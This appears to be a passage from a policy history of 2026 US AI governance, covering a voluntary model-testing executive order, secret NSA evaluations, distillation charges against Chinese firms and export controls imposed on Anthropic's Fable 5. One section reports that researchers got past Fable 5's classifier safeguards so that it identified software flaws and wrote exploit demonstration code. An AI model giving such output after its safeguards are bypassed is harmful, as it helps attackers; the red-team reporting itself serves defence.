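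The White House was divided. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and national cyber director Sean Cairncross regarded Mythos as a national security emergency. Sacks and his allies worried more about slowing American companies. The law firm Jones Walker recounts that on 30 April the administration stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing. In May Hassett, quoted by the campaign group Encode, said that companies might have to prove future models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". The FDA approves medicines in the United States.

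The officials' draft order was far milder. It asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 90 days, and it ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of company leaders, some of whom were already flying to Washington. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had each spoken to the president. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. His supporters were divided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to make testing compulsory.

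Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was to cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30, Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses secret tests to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share and repair software flaws.

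*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, does not mention Mythos, Anthropic or any other model or company, and it gives no sum of money. Trump told budget officials to find out whether existing grant programmes had funds for better ways to detect software flaws. Measured by new funding, this response to a danger was much smaller than Britain's response to ChatGPT.

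The timing still suggests that Mythos led to the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says that the company had worked with the government on the approach for ten weeks, which puts the start at about 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. Mythos probably explains why Trump signed an order that June and why it focused on hacking. But the order's basic method, voluntary testing, predated Mythos. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and CAISI had already carried out 40 evaluations of unreleased models.

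The new arrangements moved some of the testing out of public view. Görgen objects that CAISI is a civilian body that can publish its work, while the NSA's evaluations are secret and exempt from public records requests. In early May CAISI had announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then deleted the details from its website within days. Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for Sputnik, because a published list of what a model can attack would help attackers, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the tests are any good.

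### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Mythos 5, a new restricted version, but with stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems monitored each conversation and blocked requests that looked like hacking attempts. In the month before the release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on this protection. It set the filters to block many harmless requests too, so that a slightly disguised attack would probably still trigger them.

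Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut out everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model. Washington, which in 2022 had restricted the chips that Chinese companies needed to train models, was now restricting a finished model that an American company had put on sale.

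The US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon had reported a way round its safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

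Anthropic later repeated the experiment with weaker models and found that all of them, including a small and cheap one, could write the same demonstration. The company was defending its own product, but other researchers could check this claim. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

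Security specialists, who were among the people the restrictions were meant to protect, complained in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* that losing the models put defenders at a disadvantage. The United States had faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when its rules against sharing atomic secrets also kept them from allies.

The episode also raised the question of what a company must do to satisfy the government. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, proposed scoring each method of getting round a safeguard by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could discover it. In July the Cato Institute (2026), which favours small government, complained that nobody knew what made a model too dangerous to release or safe enough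 to return. It also cited OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company had delayed, reportedly at the White House's request. Trump's order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licences, but ten days later the government found another legal power to stop a release.

### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The complaint went back at least to January 2025, when Sacks said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

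If the charge is right, R1 and later Chinese models may be weaker evidence that Chinese companies can overtake American ones, because their developers learned from American models. Distillation is common, though, and Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) notes that it is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people who knew the Chinese developers thought it was only one of several reasons. The official's view makes a stronger case for limiting foreigners' access to American models, which may be part of its appeal in Washington.

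On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). He said its purpose was to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The choice of an intelligence chief continued the move of AI policy towards the security agencies, but the force was also to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

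In early November Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if he meant voluntary safeguards like those in his June order. They are harder to reconcile with the temporary export controls on Fable 5, which were a very robust form of regulation.

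No known document links the September charges, the task force or Trump's November statements to Mythos or to any other single event. By October Mythos was six months old, and officials had since dealt with the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the dispute over distillation. South Korean ministers, by contrast, explicitly linked their new programme for frontier models to Mythos.
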